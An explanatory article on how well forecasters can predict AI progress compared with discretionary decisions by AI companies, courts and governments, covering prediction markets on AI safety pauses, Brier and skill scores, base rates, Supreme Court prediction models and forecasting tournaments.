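# Forecasting the decisions of AI companies and governments

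## Two kinds of forecasting question and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means making numerical predictions about how artificial intelligence will develop and how people will respond to it, then checking those predictions against events. Forecasters include hobbyists on forecasting websites, expert panels and traders on exchanges. They face two different kinds of question. The first is how fast the technology will advance, and the second is what particular companies, regulators and heads of state will do about it. People disagree about whether anyone can forecast the second as well as the first.

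Two questions about 2026 show the contrast. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a market on a play-money exchange. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining 37 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into a single scale. In spring 2026, traders gave a 28% chance to a score of 170 to 175 and 26% to 175 to 180, the two most likely ranges. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets out the rules for a contract on a real-money exchange. The contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons before a given date. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed a price equivalent to a 10% probability with 212 days left in the year.

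Forecasters can answer the first question by extending a trend. Epoch AI puts the best score at 155 in December 2025 and the rate of increase since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which gives about 169 for the end of 2026. The traders put nearly three-quarters of their probability on 170 or more. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in Epoch AI's table, almost exactly on the trend. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the index.

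The pause question has no comparable line. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's own threshold for critical cyber capability. The same week, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

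A discretionary decision is a choice that one person or a small body is free to make either way, such as a pause in training, a veto, or a product release. A trend-driven quantity is a number that many contributions produce over time, such as the top benchmark score, revenue, or computing power. If one laboratory has a bad quarter, another laboratory's model may still raise the top score, but a decision made by one board has no such offsetting contributions.

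### A difference of degree

Benchmark scores also depend on companies' choices, since a model can set a public record only if its maker lets somebody test it. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble that independent testers had with two Anthropic models in 2026. Testers could not score Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Anthropic also suspended access to both models for a time after launch.

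Forecasters have to guess at such choices, and they can guess badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the coming year's AI progress. The median forecast for the top score on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, but the actual top score was 82%. One likely reason, according to Epoch AI's reading of the written rationales, is that many respondents expected laboratories to withhold high scores that might bring scrutiny, so their forecasts depended on disclosure as well as capability. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then removed the category, so the question could not be resolved.

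Decisions vary just as much in how free they are. Once a legislature has written a start date into a statute, the law takes effect on that date unless somebody acts to move it, so a forecaster can mostly rely on the date. Company rules can similarly constrain decisions to pause. OpenAI's new procedures require staff to pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Such pauses would depend largely on how often the alarms go off, and an observer with the data could extrapolate that rate. A rough test for any question is how many people would have to choose differently for the answer to change.

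### Where the probabilities come from

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for the same questions and the organiser scores them on the outcomes. The organiser can also combine these probabilities into a crowd forecast, usually with a median or weighted average. Crowds typically score better than their individual members, as Lu (2025) notes of sites such as Metaculus in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures language models against superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy in earlier contests. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest are made from datasets using templates, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% compared with the current month. These two groups correspond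 only roughly to questions about decisions and questions about trends, because a market can list a question about anything, including benchmark scores.

An expert survey selects people for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. For a yes-or-no question, each respondent gives a probability, and the organiser typically reports the middle one. For a quantity, each gives a median, the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The organiser can then take the median of those medians. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the aggregate this way in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, though that survey was open to anyone. Survey forecasts can become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* draws on LEAP, a panel that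 the institute surveys monthly. The median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14% accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems.

The price of a prediction market contract can serve as a rough probability. Kalshi's pause contract, for example, pays $1.00 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain 10 cents, before fees, on each contract bought at 10 cents, and so has reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is lower than the price implies have reason to sell, which pushes it down.

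How rough an estimate the market price gives depends on who is trading. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in the pause contract over 24 hours and about $5,000 since it opened, so the 10% price may have reflected only a few people's opinions. According to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing of the same contract at 13%, the exchange also bars anyone who holds material non-public information or works for a "source agency". Kalshi's rules define the source agencies as the four AI companies and The New York Times. The people best placed to know about a coming pause therefore aren't allowed to trade on it.

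### What counts as a yes

All three methods need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders now have a vulgar term for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality.

Forecasting sites define an AI pause differently. Kalshi's question covers a pause on any model or any AI research, and on a plain reading OpenAI's two-week pause in August qualifies. Even a half-day stop after a safety alert might count, if a source agency reported it. A Metaculus question for 2025, which Manifold copied in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, required a company to announce a pause, of any length, on all training runs above a certain size. OpenAI's pause would probably not have counted, since it stopped only one kind of training on some models. It would probably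 meet the criteria of another Manifold question, which requires the company to cite safety as the primary reason and take a concrete step such as halting the training of specific models. "The chance of a pause" is therefore undefined until someone specifies the criteria, and two sites can show very different probabilities even if their users agree about what will happen.

Benchmark questions also need detailed rules. Those for the index question cover changes to Epoch AI's method, models previously exposed to the test material, and models released in 2026 but tested later. They leave the final judgment to one person, Eli Lifland, so even this trend question depends in small part on discretion.

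### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who copied the June market price would have given a pause a 10% probability. That forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the question resolves no and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it resolves yes. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

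Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. Raising the number to look bold, or moving it toward 50% to look prudent, makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

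A single Brier score is very little evidence of skill, because an unlucky forecaster and a bad one can both get 0.81. Over many questions one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten will happen. When the forecasts are of quantities, 80% confidence ranges should contain the true value four times in five. In the survey of 2025 predictions, Epoch AI found that 87% of such ranges contained the eventual score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but only 58% contained the combined revenue of three AI companies. The unweighted average over the survey's seven numerical questions is about 77%, close to the target. The revenue figure is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, since all 111 ranges were checked against the same outcome, and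 one surprising year made many of them miss.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case, by always predicting the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened before. If a tenth of bills in some category become law, someone who forecasts 10% for every bill will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't show which bills are more likely to pass.

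The skill score measures what a forecast adds to a simple baseline of that sort:

Skill score = 1 − (forecast's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of zero means no improvement on the baseline, and 100% means perfect forecasts. If 10% of a set of policy questions resolve yes, always saying 10% scores 0.81 on one question in ten and 0.01 on the other nine, for an average of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A crowd that scores 0.08 on this set has a skill of 1 − 0.08/0.09, or about 11%, even though its score is much better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. If a set splits evenly between yes and no, the baseline forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25, and a crowd that scores 0.15 has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 40%.

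| Share resolving yes | Baseline's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Crowd's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40% |

The crowd with the worse Brier score showed much more forecasting skill. This matters for forecasting decisions because questions about whether a government or company will do something drastic by a certain date tend to resolve no, so forecasters can easily get a low score by predicting no. Lu likewise warns against directly comparing Brier scores between question sets of different difficulty.

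Skill scores depend on the choice of baseline, and they are noisy when the question set is small. The 10% baseline uses the share of yes answers in the set itself, which nobody knew beforehand. A cautious person who guessed 20% on every question would have scored 0.10, and against that baseline the same crowd shows a skill of 20%. With 20 questions and two yeses, the gap between 0.09 and 0.08 amounts to 0.2 of total squared error. Saying 30% instead of 10% on just one of the two events that happened reduces that error by 0.32, so one good or lucky forecast could account for all of the crowd's skill. Lu cites a calculation that even with 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities carry heavy random noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

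Researchers and forecasters disagree about what records scored in these ways show about forecasting decisions. Some think ordinary methods, such as base rates and pooled judgments, work for decisions much as they do for other events. Others think forecasters can predict trends but not single choices, and some of them doubt that a probability for a single choice means anything. A third group thinks the limit is inside information, because the people who make or prepare a decision may already know what the public is trying to guess.

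## The view that decisions can be forecast like other events

The view that ordinary forecasting methods work for decisions rests largely on research led or inspired by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades testing whether people can forecast politics. Its supporters argue that procedures, incentives and precedents push different people in power toward similar choices. A regulator usually has to publish a draft and take comments before adopting a rule, a chief executive answers to a board, and a judge has to explain any departure from precedent. A forecaster who has counted past choices therefore knows something about the next one, even without knowing the person who will make it.

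### Experts who lost to a simple rule

The view starts from experts' failure to forecast well. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* describes how Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

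*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions. (WNYC Studios gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts the three ratings separately.) The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Style of thinking separated the better experts from the worse ones, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not. Tetlock called the better group foxes, because they drew on many sources and often qualified their own arguments. He called the worse group hedgehogs, because they applied one favourite idea to everything and were very confident. Foxes sometimes did slightly better than the more-of-the-same rules, but formal statistical models beat everybody.

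Supporters of the view take this result as evidence that politics is partly predictable, though one could also take it as proof that politics is unpredictable. They argue that if a mechanical rule beats the experts, events have some regularity that the experts ignore, perhaps because they can easily think of reasons why this time is different. The study is only indirect evidence about decisions, however, since Tetlock also asked about quantities such as economic growth.

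### How the method works

To forecast whether the US Supreme Court will reverse a lower court's ruling, a forecaster first chooses a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and looks up its base rate, the share of those cases that ended in reversal. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* counts 938 reversals in 1,313 decisions since 2007, or 71.4%. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the case should therefore put the chance of reversal at about 71%.

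A narrower class may fit the case better. The Court has reversed 79.4% of the rulings it reviewed from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, but only 63.2% of those from the Seventh Circuit, in the Midwest. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, so their rates are less reliable. In the 2023 term the Court reversed all three Sixth Circuit rulings it reviewed, and in the next term it reversed two of four.

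The forecaster then adjusts for the stage the process has reached. The Court receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions from losing parties each term and hears arguments in about 80 cases. A newly filed petition has under a 1% chance of leading to an argued case and then a reversal, but once the Court has agreed to hear the case, the chance of reversal is about 71%. Bills and corporate plans are filtered in similar stages, and a forecast that uses the base rate for the wrong stage can be far off.

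Incentives explain part of that jump. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, mentions a theory that the justices have more to gain by overturning lower courts' decisions than by upholding them. Forecasters can use odds to adjust for this kind of evidence. Suppose companies in some class delay one in ten announced releases, so the odds of a delay are 1 to 9. One of them then cancels its launch event. The forecaster has to estimate how much more likely this is before a delay than before a release on schedule. If the estimate is three times as likely, multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of a delay.

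Another rule of thumb is to favour the status quo, because a drastic step usually requires several people to agree and act before the deadline, while keeping things as they are requires no action. The success of Tetlock's more-of-the-same rules supports this. But the rule's accuracy also depends on the stage of the decision, so forecasters should lean toward no change only where the base rate supports it. For example, "the lower court's ruling will stand" is an excellent forecast for a petition the Court hasn't yet considered, but it is wrong about seven times in ten for a case the Court has accepted.

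More accurate forecasters also go back and revise their forecasts more often, according to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting research by Thomas Scherer. New information can mislead them, though. Feldman describes a case about police warrants for phone location data in which the Associated Press reported, after the oral argument, that the Court seemed inclined to allow the warrants. The justices later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search.

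The last step is to combine forecasts. If one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The average forecast, 40%, gets a better score of 0.36. An average forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately, and the benefit grows with the disagreement between the forecasters. Averaging a person's forecast with a statistical one can also help. fp21 cites two studies in which this combination beat both the person and the statistics, and equal weights worked best on average.

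### Questions with a deadline

Many questions about decisions ask whether something will happen by a given date. Suppose that events of some kind have come at an average rate of r per month, and that the chance of another does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. Divide a period of t months into n short intervals. The chance of an event in each interval is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). The chance of at least one event is therefore:

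P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

At a rate of 0.1 events a month, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − exp(−1.2), or about 70%. Adding twelve monthly chances of 10% would give an impossible 120%, because the sum counts a year with two events twice.

The formula can also convert a probability into a rate. The June 2026 market price of 10% for a safety pause by the end of the year, with 212 days left, implies a rate of about 0.015 a month, or one such pause every five and a half years. Many people will find it easier to judge whether that rate is plausible than to judge the 10%. OpenAI disclosed a pause within three months. One event can't refute a 10% forecast, but it should lead a forecaster to raise the estimated rate for the next similar question.

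When nothing happens, the probability should fall as the deadline approaches. At the rate implied by the June price, the forecast should have been about 5% once half the remaining time had passed without a pause. Leaving it at 10% in effect doubles the rate.

Decisions rarely come at a constant rate. Legislatures act at the end of sessions, and companies often time their announcements for conferences. A forecaster can give each part of the period its own rate, multiply each rate by the time it covers, and add the results. If the rate is 0.02 a month for nine months and 0.2 a month for the last three, the total is 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78, and the probability is 1 − exp(−0.78), or 54%. Using the lower rate for the whole year would give 21%.

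### The intelligence tournaments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a series of forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five teams competed to forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, planned to measure the thinking styles of 2,400 volunteers and then assign them to groups that approached the questions in different ways. Its statisticians would combine the forecasts by several methods. The researchers could then test how each of these affected accuracy while competing in the tournaments.

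fp21's review gives a sense of the size of the gains. In one study of geopolitical forecasts, people without training were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and people with one hour of training were 41% more accurate. Training in probabilistic reasoning helps, especially in the use of comparison classes and base rates. In another experiment, forecasters who had to consider analogies in a structured way were right 46% of the time, against 32% for those who did not. The figure rose to 60% for people who thought of several analogies or had direct experience of the ones they used. Left to themselves, participants avoided the technique because it was hard work.

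Selecting good forecasters also helps. Superforecasters consistently predict better than other experts, which would be unlikely if high scores were mostly luck. Even strong forecasters become more accurate when they work in groups. The best groups share the work fairly equally and discuss their reasons at length. The benefit disappears if one person makes the group's decisions, and overconfident members can also make a group less accurate.

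Random guessing is a weak baseline for these results, because answering "no" to most proposals for drastic change is enough to beat it. The gap between trained and untrained forecasters is better evidence, since easy questions help both groups. But the tournaments mixed decisions with other events, so we can't tell from them whether the gains hold for decisions alone.

### Supreme Court rulings

The US Supreme Court offers a much cleaner test. Its nine justices are free to vote either way, decide dozens of cases a year, and publish the results. Researchers have scored forecasts of its rulings for more than two decades.

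Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, ran a contest between a statistical model and legal experts on the term that began in October 2002. They built the model from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six features of each case:

- the appeals court that the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of party bringing the appeal
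- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The model sorted cases by these features, using a decision tree for each justice, and ignored the legal arguments. The study compared its predictions with those of 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each expert predicted the outcome of one or more cases in their own field before the oral argument, and could use any information they liked.

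Over 68 cases, the model predicted 75.0% of outcomes correctly. The experts made 171 predictions and got 59.1% right. They were slightly better than the model at predicting individual justices' votes, by 67.9% to 66.7%, but they did worst on Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. The experts did better than the model on technical questions of court procedure, where the wording of a statute could settle the matter. Martin and colleagues caution that a different term and a different group of experts might give another result. When they used the experts' majority view on each case, the model's lead in predicting outcomes was no longer statistically significant under either of the two methods they tested for handling ties.

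According to a tally Joyner quotes in *9TH CIRCUIT*, the Court reversed or vacated (cancelled) the lower court's judgment in 59 of the 80 cases it decided that term, or 74%. The set of cases is slightly different from the contest's, but predicting reversal every time would have roughly matched the model. The contest is therefore weak evidence that the model captured much about particular cases. It is better evidence for this view's criticism of experts, who knew a great deal about each case but would have predicted more accurately by ignoring the details and following the base rate.

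A reference class cannot distinguish between cases that share the features used to define it. Two cases from that term concerned affirmative action in university admissions, one at a law school and the other for undergraduates. They matched on all six features the model used, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She did so only in the undergraduate case.

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) tested a model on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, training it for each term only on earlier terms. The model predicted 70.2% of the outcomes correctly, against 67.5% for a rule that always predicts the most common outcome of the previous ten years. That is about 8% fewer errors. Katz and colleagues chose the ten-year window with hindsight, which gave the simple rule an advantage. The model's lead shrank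 or vanished under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005.

Their work also shows how much the choice of reference class matters. For most of its history the Court upheld lower courts more often than not, but in recent decades it has reversed them more often. A rule that predicts the most common outcome among all past cases would still predict "affirm" today, and it has done badly for 50 years. Using all past cases as the reference class fails because the Court now mostly picks cases in which the justices suspect a mistake.

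Crowds have done better than either of these models. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) examines FantasySCOTUS, an online contest in which more than 7,000 people predicted votes in 425 cases between 2011 and 2017. The researchers tried over 275,000 ways of choosing and weighting the participants, using only information available before each ruling. The best method predicted 80.8% of the cases correctly. By Ballotpedia's counts, always predicting "reverse" would have been right about 70% of the time over those terms. Picking the best of so many methods somewhat inflates the crowd's figure, and participants could revise their predictions until the night before a ruling, long after hearing the justices question the lawyers. Still, the base rate alone does not easily explain an advantage of about eleven points.

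In *The Predictable Court* (2026), Stiglitz tested a language model trained on the Supreme Court's filings and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. On the 56 cases of the 2024 term, the model was right 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the FantasySCOTUS crowd and 73% for always predicting reversal. Stiglitz also reran the two older statistical models on that term, and they scored 75% and 72%, about the same as always predicting reversal.

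| Forecaster | Cases | Correct | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts, 2002 term | 68 | 59% | about 74% |
| Six-feature model, 2002 term | 68 | 75% | about 74% |
| Two-century model, 1816–2015 | about 28,000 | 70% | 67.5% |
| Best crowd method, 2011–2017 | 425 | 81% | about 70% |
| Crowd, 2024 term | not given | 76% | 73% |
| Language model, 2024 term | 56 | 82% | 73% |

The new model got only five more cases right than the simple rule would have. Its published error rates imply that it predicted nine affirmances and was right about seven, while the simple rule would have missed those seven and been right about the other two. The model's Brier score for case outcomes was 0.16. Always stating the term's actual reversal rate of 73% would have scored 0.196, so the model's skill score was about 18%. That is a real improvement if it lasts, but 56 cases are too few to show that it will.

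Stiglitz also found that the model was most accurate on the rulings the Court issued in June, getting 90% of them right. These tend to be the most controversial cases of the term, and Stiglitz suggests that the justices divide along familiar ideological lines in such cases. Supporters of the view find this encouraging because it means that even important decisions can follow a pattern.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, are more sceptical. They tested four general-purpose language models on every argued case of the 2025 term and concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' predictive ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Ideological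 alignment is arguably a regularity forecasters ought to use, but a forecaster who relies on it alone will miss the cases in which the justices depart from it, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

### Decisions without precedent

Critics object that the Supreme Court is one of the most favourable cases for forecasting, because the same people answer the same question dozens of times a year under fixed rules, and outsiders can read the arguments beforehand. Central banks' interest-rate decisions have similar advantages. Many important decisions about AI have no precedent, and the people making them may be free to change the procedure as they go. If no company has ever paused its largest training run, for example, a forecaster can't use the frequency of past pauses to estimate the chance of one.

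The usual reply is to widen the reference class. If no AI company has paused training, the forecaster can ask how often companies in other industries have suspended a profitable activity after a serious safety incident, or how often scientists have agreed to stop a line of research. The forecaster can also estimate a probability from a record with no events in it. Laplace's rule of succession does this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If something has not happened in the past ten years, the rule gives it a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of happening in the next year.

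These numbers depend heavily on choices that the data can't settle. If the forecaster counts only the last three years, because AI was a different industry before then, the same rule gives 1 in 5, or 20%. The probability more than doubles, even though the event happened in neither period. Widening the class has the same problem, since drug recalls and research moratoriums may give very different rates. Averaging over several classes protects forecasters from the worst choice but doesn't show that any of the classes is a good guide.

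The tournaments are a better reply, because their questions were about particular political and economic events and had no fixed format like the Court's, yet training in base rates still improved the forecasts. So the method doesn't need hundreds of nearly identical cases. It is harder to say whether it needs more precedent than AI decisions offer, because wars, elections and treaties have long histories.

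Gardner and Tetlock themselves expect only modest success. They point out that intelligence analysts knew about the forces that could cause unrest in Tunisia and Egypt before the uprisings of 2011. But the analysts couldn't foresee the trigger, or what millions of people would do while each was guessing what the others would do. Gardner and Tetlock compare political forecasting to weather forecasting, where forecasters have real skill but it fades quickly as they look further ahead.

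### What would count against the view

This view would be hard to defend if good forecasters, scored on many decisions, did no better than base rates available beforehand, despite showing clear skill on other questions. It would also be weaker if training and teamwork improved forecasts of other events but not of decisions. A single surprising decision would not refute it.

The claim about widening the reference class needs a separate test. Forecasters could record probabilities for first-time decisions, using wide classes chosen in advance, and then check their calibration. If they gave 50 unrelated decisions a 10% chance each, about five should happen, and chance alone would rarely produce more than nine or ten. If 15 happened, the base rates from the wide classes would be too low for decisions of this kind, even if they worked well for courts and elections.

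## The view that trends can be forecast and single choices cannot

Some forecasters will readily extend a benchmark curve by a year but think that a numerical forecast of what one president or chief executive will do is little better than a guess. They can accept the Supreme Court results because a court that decides dozens of similar cases a year produces something like a trend. They are especially doubtful about single choices that nobody has faced before. They argue that averaging makes large totals predictable but doesn't help with one decision, that people in conflict have reason to hide their intentions, and that small accidents can tip a choice made by one person. They also assume that forecasters predict trends well, but the record is mixed.

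### Averaging

Suppose 400 people each choose yes with a probability of 60%, and none of them influences another. On average, 60% of them will choose yes. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from its average, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0245

The typical miss is about 2.5 percentage points, so a forecaster who predicts a share between 55% and 65% will be right about 95 times in 100. With 40,000 people, the typical miss would shrink to a quarter of a point, because unexpected yeses and noes mostly cancel.

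If the forecaster has to predict the answer of just one of these people, the best available forecast is 60%. That forecast scores 0.16 if the person says yes and 0.36 if the person says no, so its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Always saying 50%, which requires no knowledge, scores 0.25, only 0.01 worse.

Committee decisions fall between single choices and trends in how easy they are to forecast. If nine people vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority for yes is about 73%, and the best expected Brier score is 0.20. With 101 voters, the chance is about 98% and the best expected score is 0.02. On this reasoning, a vote in a large legislature is easier to forecast than the president's decision to sign or veto the bill.

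The calculation takes the 60% as given, however, and it might only reflect what the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose that 240 of the 400 people always say yes and the other 160 always say no. An outsider who can't tell them apart will still give each person a 60% chance. But someone who learns which group a person belongs to can predict that person perfectly. A score of 0.24 is therefore the best possible only if nobody can learn anything more before the choice. Supporters of the view have to argue for that separately in each case. (The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes went further, and doubted that some uncertain events have a numerical probability at all.)

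In many single choices, one outcome is also much more likely than the other. If a president vetoes few bills, a forecaster can get a low Brier score by giving the base rate for every bill. The averaging argument still partly holds here, because that forecaster can't say which bill the president will veto.

Averaging also works only if the individual choices are mostly independent. Suppose there is an even chance of a scandal that would affect all 400 people. If it breaks, each has a 40% chance of saying yes, and if it doesn't, each has an 80% chance. Any one person's overall chance is still 60%, but the share who say yes will be close to either 40% or 80%. A forecast of 60% will miss by about 20 points either way, and adding more people won't help. Party discipline has this effect in legislatures, and a shared technical breakthrough can have it in AI.

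### Choices meant to surprise

People in conflict often lose if their opponents can predict them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect each other, explains why. Suppose an AI company can launch its new model in May or October, and a rival can prepare a competing launch for only one of them. If the rival prepares for the same month, the company gains nothing. Otherwise the company gains 3 points from a May launch or 2 from an October launch, and the rival loses the same amount.

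| Company's gain | Rival prepares for May | Rival prepares for October |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches in May | 0 | 3 |
| Company launches in October | 2 | 0 |

If the company always launches in May, which looks like the better month, the rival will prepare for May and the company will gain nothing. The same is true of October. The company does better by choosing between the two months at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

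Let q be the probability of a May launch. If the rival prepares for May, the company gains only from October launches, for an average of 2(1 − q). If the rival prepares for October, the average is 3q. The company's safest choice makes these two amounts equal, so that the rival can't reduce its gain by guessing well:

2(1 − q) = 3q, so q = 0.4

The company launches in May 40% of the time and gains 1.2 points on average whatever the rival does. Any other mix lets the rival reduce that average. With an even split, for example, the rival can hold the company to an average of 1 point by preparing for May every time. By the same calculation, the rival should prepare for May 60% of the time, which is why the company launches less often in its more valuable month.

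An outsider who understands this game perfectly can say only that a May launch has a 40% chance, a forecast with an expected Brier score of 0.24. More research into the company's character or history wouldn't improve the forecast, because the company decides by something like tossing a weighted coin. This argument is stronger than the one about averaging, because even the company's chief executive can't know the decision before the toss.

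But the argument covers only choices in which being predictable is a disadvantage, and in many decisions about AI it helps. A company that promises to pause training at a certain level of risk wants regulators and rivals to believe it. A government that threatens a fine gets more compliance if companies are sure it will carry out the threat. Customers and investors generally prefer to know release dates. The argument fits export controls, surprise inspections and the timing of competing launches much better than it fits safety commitments or routine rules. Even where it applies, people are poor at choosing randomly, and a patient observer may find a pattern.

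### Accidents

One person's choice can depend on things no forecaster could know about, such as a bad night's sleep or who happened to speak last in a meeting. These influences mostly cancel out in a large group, but they may determine what one person decides.

Accidents are more likely to change a decision when it is close. Suppose a decision-maker's reasons can be measured on a single scale, and accidents add a random push in either direction that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If the reasons favour yes by two units, the person will say yes about 98% of the time. If they favour yes by only a quarter of a unit, the probability drops to about 60%. So the argument shows only that close choices are unpredictable, not single choices in general. It may still apply to many of the questions people care about, because few people open a prediction market on a decision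 that looks obvious.

Accidents can also come from outside, like the security incident that OpenAI cited for its August pause. Nobody could have predicted in June when it would happen, but a forecaster could have estimated a useful probability of a pause from how often serious incidents happen and how often a company stops work after one. If such incidents came twice a year and led to a pause one time in four, pauses would come at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. Both inputs are invented, but records of incidents could supply better ones.

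Accidents affect trends too, but trends often recover, because companies usually still release a delayed model. A veto or a merger happens once, and nothing later undoes an accident's effect on the result.

### Two early tests of trend forecasting

Past forecasts of AI progress are one test of how well forecasters can predict trends. The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

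The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

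This gives the view some support, since a trend must have some regularity if extending a straight line predicts it as well as a crowd of experts does. But the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a good forecast for such questions whether or not anyone understands the trend. The pooled result also doesn't show how well extrapolation worked for AI alone.

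The human forecasters did badly on the AI questions, and superforecasters did worse than experts. Participants in the tournament made predictions about three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). They also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

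| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

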